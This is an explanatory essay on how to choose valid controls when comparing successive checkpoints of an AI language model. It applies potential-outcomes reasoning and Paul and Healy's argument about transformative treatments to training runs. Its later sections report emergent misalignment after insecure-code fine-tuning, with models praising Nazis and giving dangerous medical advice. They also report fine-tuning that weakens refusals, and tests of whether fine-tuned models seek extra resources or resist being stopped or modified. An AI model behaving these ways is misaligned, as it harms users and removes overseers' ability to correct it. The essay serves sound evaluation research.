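# Valid controls for comparing successive checkpoints of an AI model

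## What a control is when the subject is a model

In an experiment, a control is a subject or group that does not receive the treatment, which shows what would have happened without it. Developers of AI language models run such experiments when they train a model further, keep an unchanged copy of the version they started from, put the same questions to both, and attribute the difference in the answers to the training. This design looks stronger than most experiments on people because the two copies were identical until the training began. The results are harder to interpret when training changes what a model favours or refuses as well as what it can do, because many of the available measurements depend on those preferences.

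### Weights, checkpoints and stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. It is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it exactly and run it years later.

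The longest part of training teaches the model to predict text and produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The model continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009.

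Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training is all the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, which mostly teaches it to use a conversational format and follow instructions. Preference fine-tuning trains it towards answers that people prefer, and largely concerns style and tastes that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model a reward when a program verifies its answer, for example to a mathematics problem.

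Preference fine-tuning has two common forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model or generating new answers during training.

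Developers chain these methods together. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that starts from a public base model and has eight stages, each of which trains the checkpoint produced by the previous one. A finished assistant therefore has a series of earlier checkpoints, and any that the developer kept can serve as a frozen control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger, so the changes between these checkpoints matter more than they used to.

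### Treatments and potential outcomes

A treatment is whatever the experimenter does to a subject, and an outcome is what the experimenter measures afterwards. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a subject would show with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome the same subject would show without it. The effect of the treatment on that subject is

Y(1) − Y(0).

For any subject who gets the treatment, Y(0) is a counterfactual, the outcome that would have happened without the treatment. The estimand is the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate, stated precisely enough that it can be read only one way. "The effect of safety training" is too vague to be an estimand, but "the difference in refusal rate between this model after the training run and the same model with no further training" is specific enough.

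Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named the central obstacle the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A causal effect is the difference between a unit's outcomes under treatment and under control, and nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so one of the two test scores will never exist.

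An invented example in Scott Cunningham's textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* shows that comparing treated with untreated patients can be badly misleading. Ten patients each have two possible remaining lifespans, one with a ventilator and one without. Ventilators would raise the average from 5.0 years to 5.6, although they would harm some patients, such as patient 7, who would live one year with a ventilator and ten without. A doctor with perfect foresight gives each patient whichever option is better. The five on ventilators then live 7.0 years on average, and the other five live 7.4. A researcher who sees only these results would conclude that ventilators shorten life by 0.4 years, when their average effect across all ten patients is to lengthen it by 0.6.

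The error arises because the doctor's choice depended on the outcomes. If a coin flip determines who is treated instead, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their means estimates the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over the whole population. Holland called this the statistical solution and acknowledged that it replaces the effect on a particular unit with an average over many, which may be irrelevant to the unit of interest when effects vary widely. In *Transformative Treatments*, the philosopher L.A. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy write that researchers ask about groups instead of individuals because no person has a perfect duplicate to serve as a control. They also argue that even the averaged comparison is undermined when a treatment replaces its subjects' core preferences.

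### What copying changes

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) traces the problem to the fact that "we generally do not have identical replicas of the observational units". A checkpoint can be replicated exactly by copying its file. An experimenter can train one copy, leave the other frozen, and run both on the same questions. The trained copy supplies Y(1), the outcome with training, and the frozen copy supplies Y(0), the outcome without it, both for the same starting model. The experimenter can then subtract Y(0) from Y(1) without a second group of models or random assignment.

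Holland called this approach the scientific solution. It rests on the assumptions that laboratory workers make about their equipment. One of them, unit homogeneity, is that two units would respond alike to the same treatment. Chemists and engineers prepare their samples carefully to make this plausible, but they can never prove it. Two copies of a checkpoint, however, are identical bit for bit, and a program can confirm this in seconds.

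Holland's other approach is to measure a single unit twice, first under the control condition and then under the treatment. This works only if the control response stays the same over time and the first measurement does not change the unit. A light switch meets both conditions well enough. People rarely do, because between tests they grow older, remember the questions, or recover from an illness. A frozen model does not age, and answering a questionnaire does not change its weights. The usual objection to before-and-after designs, that the subject would have changed anyway, therefore does not apply to it.

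Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin warn against reasoning this way in *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook, where they call it "a fundamental mistake" to view the same object at two times as the same unit. A person with a headache tonight may be more sensitive to aspirin than last week, or may have started with a worse headache. They define an effect as a comparison of two outcomes at the same moment after treatment, not of outcomes before and after it. They grant that time often makes little difference to inanimate objects, such as a tap that has always run when turned, but they object to treating that assumption as part of the definition of a unit. The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects the warning in the discussion under his blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*. He agrees that carrying a result from one unit today to the same unit tomorrow takes assumptions, but says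 that carrying it from one unit to another does too.

For forked models, the dispute matters less than it might seem, provided the experimenter reruns the frozen copy alongside the trained one. The frozen copy then behaves as the model would behave today without further training, which gives the same-moment comparison Imbens and Rubin ask for. Scores saved from last year may not give that comparison, because the testing software, prompt wording or sampling settings may have changed even if the weights have not.

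Differences in the test setup can ruin a comparison even when both models are tested on the same day. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language agents, the baseline models ran with their weights rounded to roughly four bits each and the fine-tuned model with roughly eight, and no run tested both at the same precision. The study therefore says that its data do not identify the effect of training alone, and it lists chat templates and limits on output length among the other things that can affect the results. The remedy is detailed record-keeping. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ties every open checkpoint to an exact version identifier and every call to a commercial model to a dated snapshot.

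The same study shows that the forked design can be used only where the base model is available. Companies that sell access to a model through an interface do not offer its base model as well, so no analysis of their products can separate the effect of post-training from other differences between the models. The study therefore uses three open series, two built on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, each with its base, SFT, preference-optimised and reinforcement-trained checkpoints.

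Even with open weights, "both terms observed" needs some care. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so each Y is an average over repeated answers. And Y(1) belongs to one particular run, when another run of the same recipe would have ended somewhere slightly different. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, build this into their definition. For a training recipe ψ and a change a to that recipe, the effect on an outcome y is

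τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ∅ stands for leaving the recipe as it was. Their ideal experiment trains many models with the change and many without, then compares the averages. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so nobody runs that experiment at full scale. An old checkpoint is already on the disk, which probably explains much of its popularity as a control.

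### Three questions put to one comparison

Subtracting the frozen copy's score from the trained copy's shows what the whole training run did. A developer may instead want to know what one part of the run did, or whether the later model is better, and the subtraction doesn't show either.

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Imbens and Rubin illustrate this with the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college. If she had not gone, she might have joined the army or an artists' colony. Each alternative implies a different job and therefore a different effect of college, so the effect has no definite size until someone names the alternative. For models, "no further training" is a definite alternative, but it is only one of many.

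Suppose a checkpoint refuses 40 out of 100 requests that its developer classes as harmful. The developer makes three copies and leaves the first unchanged. It trains the second on 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of which show an assistant declining such a request. It trains the third on the same conversations, except that ordinary exchanges replace those 1,000. The three copies then score as follows:

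| Copy | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 40 |
| Trained with refusal examples | 85 |
| Trained with ordinary conversations instead | 60 |

The copy trained on refusal examples gave 45 more refusals than the frozen copy and 25 more than the third copy, which had other training. Both figures are correct, but 45 is the effect of the whole training run and 25 is the effect of the refusal examples. A developer who reports 45 as the effect of the refusal examples credits them with 20 refusals that ordinary assistant training would have produced without them. The third copy is a matched control and, unlike the frozen copy, requires its own training run.

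*LeakScale* (2026) applies this logic to measure how much a model's test score rises when its training data contained material from the test. It trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model, one on each half of the material. For each family of test problems, it then takes the accuracy of the adapter that saw the family's key association (A) and subtracts the accuracy of the one that didn't (B). The base model's accuracy cancels out, since (A − base) − (B − base) = A − B, and so does any effect that this form of fine-tuning has equally on both adapters.

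Open model families provide several ready-made counterfactuals. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies OLMo 3 7B, a base model from which the developers trained one line for explicit reasoning, another for conversation, and a third by reinforcement learning without SFT. Comparing the reasoning model with the base shows the effect of all its post-training, while comparing it with the conversational model shows how two post-training programmes differ. *Rufus-Air* makes the second kind of comparison, using as its baseline GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own assistant built from the same base model. A gap between those two reflects every difference between the two companies' recipes, so it cannot be attributed to any single ingredient.

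The effect of a single change to training is hard to isolate because several changes tend to be made at once. The second version of the training set in *Learning When to Withdraw* altered at least six features, including the number of steps and the share of scenarios devoted to repairs, which fell from 55% to 40%. The study does not credit any one of them, since that would require further experiments. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found the same problem with edits to prompts. When they switched the patient's gender in medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but it also did so 14.1% of the time when they only reworded a sentence, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias.

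The right control also depends on when the training stage happened. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage by asking how the final model would behave if that stage's updates had never happened. For the last stage, that model is the checkpoint saved just before it. For an earlier stage, Y(0) is a model that skipped the stage but went through all the later ones. That model doesn't exist unless someone trains it, so Zhang and colleagues estimate its behaviour mathematically. Adding the ingredient to a finished model is an alternative, but it can measure a different effect. König and colleagues point to privacy researchers who fine-tune a model on private data over several passes, when the original training would include only one. Repetition strengthens memorisation, so these experiments overstate how much a model would leak.

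Y(1) − Y(0) measures a change along a scale that somebody chose, which doesn't by itself show whether the later model is better. On an arithmetic test, the answer key is independent of both models, and people agree that a higher score is an improvement. The 45 extra refusals have no such key, so the developer's safety team may count them as progress, while a toxicologist whose legitimate questions are among them will count them as a loss. If the graders are language models, or if the model rates its own conduct, the standard may have shifted along with the behavior it measures, because the frozen copy would grade by the preferences it had before the run and its successor by the preferences it has now.

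## The argument that some treatments invalidate their own control group

The problem of subjects whose preferences change during an experiment was first raised about people, before it came up with models. Paul and Healy's *Transformative Treatments* (*Noûs*, 2018) is about interventions that change people's core values. Their candidates from ordinary life include having a child, fighting in a war, going through medical or law school, and undergoing a sudden religious conversion.

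The paper makes two claims, one of which holds up much better than the other. The underdetermination claim is that an experiment's results may fit two explanations equally well: the treatment brought out a preference the subjects already had, or it replaced that preference with a new one. The mismatch claim is that if the treatment replaced the subjects' preferences, the treated group no longer corresponds to its control group, so the comparison between them is no longer valid.

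### Vampires and economics students

Paul and Healy start with an ideal study of two worlds that are identical until time t1, when an experimenter treats the population of one of them. Any difference between the populations at a later time t2 is due to the treatment. In a real experiment, researchers randomly divide a pool of subjects, and the untreated half stands in for the untreated world.

In the paper's main thought experiment, psychologists divide a pool of undergraduates into treatment and control groups and ask them all what they think of vampires and of becoming one. A vampire then bites everyone in the treatment group. Afterwards, the control group's views have not changed, but the bitten students, only a few of whom had liked the idea beforehand, all report richer lives, rewarding new sensations and no desire to go back. Paul and Healy conclude that the bite turned the students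 into vampires, who prefer being vampires. Someone who saw only these results might instead conclude that it had satisfied a wish the students never knew they had.

The paper concedes that the cause of the change is clear in the vampire example only because the story stipulates what a bite does. In the second example, it is unclear how the change came about. Half of a randomly divided group of students takes an introductory economics course, and everyone takes tests of selfishness and altruism before and after. Many of those who took the course become more selfish, while the others stay as they were. Random assignment rules out the possibility that selfish students chose economics, which is the usual problem with observational studies of this question. But the course may have indoctrinated the students, or it may have given them the tools to make choices they had always wanted to make. The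 test scores would be the same in both cases, although a university would judge the course very differently.

It is doubtful that economics courses have this effect. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) studied four intermediate microeconomics courses by comparing changes over time between groups. It found no discernible effect on students' self-interest, or on how self-interested students believed other people to be. This weakens the example as a description of real classrooms but doesn't affect the argument, which is about what a researcher could conclude if the effect did appear.

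### Two routes to the same result

Paul and Healy describe the "revealed" explanation as a case of double prevention. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) defines this as one thing preventing a second from preventing a third. In a standard example, a fighter escorting a bomber shoots down an interceptor that would have shot down the bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. Without the fighter there would have been no bombing, although the fighter dropped no bombs. Similarly, the economics students may have had a selfish disposition all along, held in check by something such as guilt until the course removed it. If the course instead indoctrinated them, it created the selfishness directly.

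In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes dependence from production. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event produces another if it helps bring the other about. A controlled experiment tests for dependence by withholding the course from some students and seeing whether they become selfish anyway. They do not under either explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the two cases. Philosophers disagree about whether double prevention counts as causation, and Skow argues that it does only when it interrupts a preventer already at work. The underdetermination claim holds either way, since Paul and Healy count the course as the cause of the selfishness in both cases.

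A more careful pre-test could show which students the course affects, but not how it affects them. The experimenters could sort students into highly selfish, highly unselfish and intermediate groups, then randomise within each, a design known as blocking or stratification. They would learn, for example, whether the course affects only students who start in the middle. But two students can get the same low score for different reasons, since one may have a selfish streak that she suppresses while the other has none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on dispositions, objects can differ in their dispositions solely because of what they would do in circumstances that never occur. No method exists for assigning people by whether the course would draw out a preference or have to create one, which is what Paul and Healy say the experimenters would need.

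The experimenters could also ask the students how the course affected them. In the example, some say that it changed the kind of person they are, and others say that it helped them see their decisions in a new way. But a student who credits the course with clearer thinking may have been indoctrinated, and one who claims a transformation may simply be a little better educated and reluctant to admit earlier foolishness. People also rationalise, avoid regret and adjust their wishes to what they have. Paul and Healy still treat testimony as evidence, because researchers can learn from it that a treatment may have been transformative, but they deny that it can rule out the rival explanation.

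### Whether the control group still matches

According to the mismatch claim, random assignment makes the two groups alike at t1, but a treatment that replaces the core preferences of everyone who receives it makes the treated group at t2 a new population in psychological terms. Paul and Healy conclude that the old control group is "ineligible as a control at t2". They compare the vampire study to one in which an assistant pushes the subjects out of a side door and replaces them with strangers. They mean that the original psychological self, the cluster of values and traits that a study of attitudes is about, is gone, not that a transformed person, such as a new parent, is literally someone else.

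A commenter called jrc, responding to Andrew Gelman's 2016 blog post about Paul and Healy's paper, accepted the underdetermination claim but rejected this one. jrc wrote that a control group has to show what the treated group would have been like at t2 without the treatment, and that it does so if the two groups were alike at t1 and would have developed alike if left alone. The control group does not also have to resemble the treated group at t2. Ordinary people change between t1 and t2 as well, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them as controls. If the treatment has turned one group into a different population, the experiment has detected a large effect.

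This objection succeeds against the mismatch claim as a general claim about experiments. The side-door comparison fails because the strangers' attitudes come from outside the experiment, so some of the difference between them and the control group existed before it began. The vampires' attitudes all come from the original students and the bite. In the paper's own ideal study, which compares duplicate worlds, if the bite transformed everyone in one world, the two populations would differ at t2 just as much as the two groups of undergraduates do. Yet Paul and Healy attribute any difference between duplicate worlds to the treatment. The inference therefore cannot fail just because the groups don't resemble each other at t2.

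Another commenter, Z, wanted the paper's point stated rigorously in terms of counterfactuals, and asked which type of estimand was supposed to be unidentifiable and under what assumptions about the treatment. An estimand is unidentifiable when even unlimited data from the design would not settle its value. The paper doesn't specify the estimand, and the average difference between bitten and unbitten students is plainly identifiable. An anonymous commenter agreed with jrc and added that randomised trials are well known to provide evidence that an effect exists without explaining how it arises, which is why statisticians have a separate theory of mediation, the study of the intermediate steps through which a cause works. Tom Passin thought the vampire study was badly planned, since any difference between two groups has many possible explanations and an experimenter has to design the study around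 the one of interest. Gelman was more sympathetic. He observed that researchers expect a treatment to transform something, but their statistical models typically handle the treatment and control conditions as symmetrical.

The discussion contains no answer to jrc. Paul replied to Passin, restating the underdetermination claim and saying that the deep issue was "finkishness", a term from the philosophy of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) credits the philosopher C.B. Martin with refuting the natural view that calling a glass fragile just means that it would break if struck. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything hits it. The glass is fragile, but it would not break if struck.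 Its fragility is finkish because testing for it would remove it.

The lack of a disposition can be finkish too. Martin describes a dead wire attached to a machine that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so anyone who tested the wire would find current. On this reading, the vampire's bite works like the machine. Making a student a vampire is the only way to find out whether she would enjoy being one, but it also gives her the preference, so her enthusiasm afterwards is no evidence of what she wanted before.

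This partly answers the complaint that trials were never meant to reveal mechanisms. Researchers can often measure an intermediate step, such as a hormone level between a drug and a change in mood, but they cannot easily do so when the event that would display a preference may also create it. However, the appeal to finkishness does not support the mismatch claim, and jrc's objection to that claim stands.

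The paper seems to have drawn no published reply, although there is a large literature on Paul's earlier book, *Transformative Experience*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a "Replacement Model" in which the person who contemplates a transformation ceases, in some sense, to exist. It reports that the philosopher Chan tries to make this coherent by treating the earlier and later persons as metaphysically the same but with different practical identities, made up of things like core preferences and life goals. This separates the body that goes through an experiment from the self whose interests the experiment may be about.

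Paul had used that separation in an exchange with the psychologist Paul Bloom, which Gelman's blog reproduced as *Transformative experiences* (2015). Suppose the data show that people who have children end up happy, but a woman deciding whether to have a child expects to be miserable. The later woman may be happy, as the data suggest, but Paul asks whether having the child would make the present woman happier or only produce a different person who is happy. jrc's objection doesn't answer this, because a control group shows how happy the woman would have been without the child, but not who gains from the difference. The mismatch claim is much more plausible as a claim about questions of this kind, and the paper's qualifications, such as "at least in the intended sense", allow that reading.

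### What carries over to copied models

Paul and Healy do not discuss AI, and no published work seems to have applied their argument to training runs. What follows therefore extrapolates from a paper about people.

The frozen copy remains a valid control for the total effect of a training run on behaviour, however much the run changed the model's values. The case is even stronger than the one jrc made for people, because two groups of students must be alike on average and develop alike if left alone, while two copies of a checkpoint start out identical and the frozen one never changes. In the earlier example, where refusals rose from 40 to 85, the training run added 45, whether or not the two versions still share any values.

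The underdetermination claim still holds when the control is an exact copy of the earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint may already have tended to decline harmful requests, with a stronger tendency to obey any instruction overriding it, and training may have weakened the tendency to obey. Alternatively, training may have created the tendency to decline where none existed. The subtraction gives 45 in both cases, so even a perfect control cannot show how the change came about.

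Copies do let an experimenter search for an existing preference more thoroughly than anyone could with a student, because a frozen model can be tested in thousands of fresh sessions without earlier questions influencing later answers. If the model begins to decline harmful requests as soon as the prompt stops demanding obedience, that is some evidence that the tendency was there before the training. The evidence is weak if the new prompt also describes a scrupulous assistant, because a base model continues text in whatever voice the text sets up, and would probably produce refusals for that character even if it had no tendency of its own to refuse. The prompt would then produce the behavior that the test was meant to detect, as Martin's machine supplies the current.

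An experimenter can also build the starting models, training one copy to have a preference and then to hide it, while another copy never learns the preference. Both could then go through the same training. This comes close to the assignment that Paul and Healy say is unavailable for people. It would show whether the two histories leave different traces, but not which history an ordinary checkpoint had.

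Asking the model is a poor substitute for a control, as asking students is, and for some questions it is unnecessary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how a change would affect their own behaviour, but notes that these predictions are not useful in themselves because "one could just run the counterfactual instead of asking the model". The study concerns changes to prompts, but the same point applies to training when the earlier checkpoint still exists. However, rerunning that checkpoint does not show whether the training revealed a preference or replaced one.

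The word "revealed" is also harder to apply to a model. A student's selfishness might be held back by something outside her, such as a watchful teacher. Training changes only the weights, so any obstacle it removes was part of the model. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition that another part of it always blocks. Lewis was inclined to say it can. Others say such an object lacks the disposition, and on their view training never reveals a preference, because any preference that appears afterwards is new. A researcher who reports that training revealed a preference should therefore say which behaviour, under which conditions, would count as having had that preference before training.

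Unchanged behaviour does not prove that a preference has persisted. Lewis describes a glass that has one property making it fragile and would, if struck, instantly lose that property and gain another that also makes it fragile. The glass would still break, but because of the second property rather than the first. Likewise, two checkpoints might refuse the same 40 requests, the earlier because it avoids certain words and the later because it responds to the harm described. Comparing their refusal rates would show no effect, even though training had replaced one disposition with another.

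The narrower mismatch claim, about whose gain a change is, carries over as well. It applies when a developer asks something that presupposes one continuing subject, such as whether training helped the model act on what it already valued. Here the theory of mediation gives a precise answer to Z's request for an estimand. Let M be the model's core preferences, M(0) those of the frozen copy and M(1) those of the trained one. Let Y(a, m) be the degree to which the model's conduct serves its old preferences when it has had training a (1 for the run, 0 for none) and holds preferences m. The two checkpoints give the total effect,

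Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The developer's question requires a different quantity,

Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)),

which is the gain for a model that acquired everything else from the training but kept its old preferences. Statisticians call this a natural direct effect. Neither checkpoint supplies Y(1, M(0)), because the run that improved the model's skills also changed its preferences.

An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. A coding model can choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair for each of 100 faulty programs. Before training, it prefers thorough repairs, attempts 80 of them and succeeds at 24, or 30%. Training rewards speed as well as correctness. The later checkpoint attempts only 20 thorough repairs and succeeds at 18, or 90%. Measured by successful thorough repairs, the kind the model originally preferred, the total effect of training is 18 − 24,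 a loss of 6. If the model had kept that preference, attempting 80 thorough repairs and succeeding at 90% of them, it would have completed 72, a gain of 48.

The figure of 72 assumes that the later model would do as well on the 60 programs it no longer chooses to repair thoroughly. This cannot be confirmed from either checkpoint, and those programs may be harder. Instructing the model to repair all 80 thoroughly and counting the successes is a sensible test of skill, but it still assumes that the model works as well under instruction as it would if it favoured the task. Even a reliable count of 72 would describe a model that does not exist, so it could not show that this training run helped the earlier model get what it valued. If the earlier checkpoint chose thorough repairs out of superficial habit and had favoured speed all along, then the run did help. The estimand therefore depends on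 what the earlier checkpoint valued, which brings back the underdetermination problem.

Forking a model leaves two successors, whereas a person goes through a transformation in one body, which gives "she benefited" something to refer to. The frozen successor has every property of the original, including its preferences. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats retraining a system's models as redesigning the system, which can alter properties other than its accuracy. Engineers may reasonably call the redesigned system the same product, but the shared name does not establish that the later checkpoint has the interests or aims of the earlier one. Anyone who claims that training was good for the model therefore has to specify which checkpoint's preferences define the good.

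The argument about control groups doesn't require a model to be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of transformation: learning what an experience is like, and changing in core preferences or goals. Only the second matters here. Economists ordinarily understand a preference as a general disposition to choose one thing over another, and things that aren't conscious can have dispositions, as Lewis's examples of a glass and a wire show. A model can have preferences in this sense if it makes the same choices across rewordings, settings and repeated samples.

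The argument requires such stable dispositions to exist before training, since otherwise there is nothing to reveal or replace. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents* (2019), raise the same doubt about Paul's account of people, asking whether they have any preferences to decide over in the first place. The doubt is most serious for base models. If a base model favours caution or recklessness depending on whose voice it is continuing, and the assistant trained from it favours caution in both cases, then training has given it a settled preference where it had none. When both checkpoints are assistants, the earlier one is more likely to have a real preference, but the developer has to establish that by testing the frozen copy across many prompts before describing the preference as revealed or replaced.

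## Experiments that retrain a matched control model

A developer may suspect that one part of a training run, such as a batch of customer conversations containing careless advice, changed the model's behavior. As the invented refusal example showed, a frozen control can't isolate the effect of that part, because the control also missed the rest of the training, and even harmless training often changes how a model behaves.

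### What harmless training does

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. They used versions that omit all safety-related questions, and took a random subset of Alpaca so that each collection had 14,624 pairs. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each fulfilled. Both models complied substantially more often after training on either collection, although the training data contained no harmful examples. If a developer had added a few dubious conversations to Dolly, trained a model on the mixture and compared it with a frozen copy of the original model, they would have wrongly attributed to those conversations an increase that Dolly causes by itself.

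The same study tested whether the rise came from the content of the data or from the process of fine-tuning. The researchers had Llama answer the training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers, much as a surgeon performing a sham operation makes the incision and does nothing else. The model then complied far less often than it did after training on the original answers. One pass through its own Dolly answers made it safer than it had been before fine-tuning, and further passes left it only slightly less safe than at the start. Most of the damage therefore came from the unfamiliar content or format of the original answers, and little came from updating the weights. Because the effect of fine-tuning varies with the data, an experimenter can't measure it once and subtract it from every later result.

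### Dividing the change in two

A matched control separates the ingredient from the rest of the training. Let F be the score of the frozen copy, M that of the matched control and T that of the treated model. Then

T − F = (T − M) + (M − F).

In the refusal example, with F = 40, M = 60 and T = 85, this gives 45 = 25 + 20. The identity holds for any value of M, because M cancels, so it doesn't establish what either term measures. Whether T − M is the effect of the ingredient depends on how the experimenter produced M.

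Both copies have to start from the same checkpoint and receive the same amount of training, in the same form and with the same settings. The control needs a substitute for the ingredient, and the experimenter has to say what it is, because the result is the ingredient's effect relative to that substitute. Both copies also have to be given the same tests. The difference between their results has to be larger than chance would produce between two runs of the same recipe, which the next section covers.

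M − F needs similar care. It is the effect of the control's whole training run, substitute included, and another substitute would give another value. It can also be close to zero for one outcome and large for another. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of Wikipedia advocacy and the values of language models, fine-tuned one copy of a model on animal-welfare material and another on control material. It then measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. On animal-welfare text the frozen model scored 11.9, the control 12.4 and the treated model 8.4, so

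−3.5 = −4.0 + 0.5.

Here the frozen copy would have been almost as good a control as the matched one, because training on unrelated text barely affects how well a model predicts writing about animals, though it can change refusals much more easily.

### The insecure-code experiments

In research on harmful fine-tuning, the practice of training matched controls goes back to a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on programming conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user had not requested and was not warned about. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

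They also trained two controls, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) both recount that neither control showed the effect. The secure-code control rules out the possibility that any training on code makes a model misbehave. The educational control is a closer match to the treated model, because the assistant writes insecure code in both datasets and only the user's request differs. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of training a model to supply insecure code unasked, and the result suggested that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misbehavior.

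The main evaluation had eight questions, each asked many times. Answers to the same question tend to be correlated, so a study of this kind has only eight independent observations for each model, however many answers it collects.

### Varying the dose of harmful advice

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran a much more precise version of the experiment on two open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does not. The training material was a published set of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one.

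Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on all 6,000 questions, varying the share of harmful answers (the dose) across eleven levels from 0% to 100%. He also trained copies of Llama at four doses. To raise the dose, he replaced correct answers with harmful answers to the same questions. Every copy was trained on the same questions, with the same number of examples and training settings. The matched control is the 0% copy, trained only on correct advice. Kaplan also ran the unmodified model in every session, which supplies F.

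The tests covered three dispositions. The first test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs. The second used another 30 questions, also in six wordings each, to check whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model sorted the answers into aligned and not aligned. Each comparison paired the two models' answers to the same wording, and the error estimates counted each question, rather than each wording, as one independent observation.

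Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test in which each model answered every question twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers was due to chance. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

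Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that each test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. This equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest answers hardly varied, so 30 questions could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and for the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

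The table shows the result of applying the identity to Qwen with reasoning on. The first three columns give the percentage of aligned answers, which for harmful requests means refusals.

| | Unmodified (F) | Correct advice (M) | Harmful advice (T) | T − F | T − M | M − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 87.1 | 78.6 | 62.3 | −24.8 | −16.3 | −8.5 |
| Self-interest | 95.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | −11.1 | −12.1 | +1.0 |
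| Acceptance of oversight | 91.4 | 88.5 | 85.8 | −5.6 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

After training on harmful advice, the model's refusal rate was 24.8 points lower than the frozen copy's and 16.3 points lower than the matched control's. The control, which was trained on correct medical advice, refused 8.5 points less often than the frozen copy. That 8.5-point difference is within the noise, since comparable tests with reasoning on could reliably detect only changes of about 11 to 15 points. The 16.3-point difference was detectable when measured by the model that sorted the answers, but a second scorer, which graded each answer from 1 to 7, did not detect it. The results therefore leave open whether training on correct advice weakens refusals in this setting.

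Two other comparisons suggest that the effect is real. With reasoning off, the correct-advice copy of Qwen refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the unmodified model, well above the smallest drop the test could detect, which was roughly 23 points. On Llama the drop was 19 points, about the smallest detectable. Kaplan planned neither comparison in advance and labels both exploratory, but they agree with Fraser and colleagues' findings on other models and data.

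In the self-interest row, the correct-advice copy was, if anything, slightly better than the unmodified model, so the comparison with the frozen control slightly understates the harm. This is why subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for using a frozen control. The oversight figures are too small to support any conclusion.

The share of the damage due to the ingredient also depends on the scale. In percentage points, correct advice accounts for 8.5 of the 24.8, about a third. The three refusal rates correspond to compliance rates of 12.9%, 21.4% and 37.7%. Correct advice therefore multiplied compliance by about 1.7, and the harmful answers multiplied it again by about 1.8, so the two steps look almost equal as ratios. Both accounts are correct, but anyone who reports "the share due to the ingredient" has to name the scale.

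### Changes that a good control can miss

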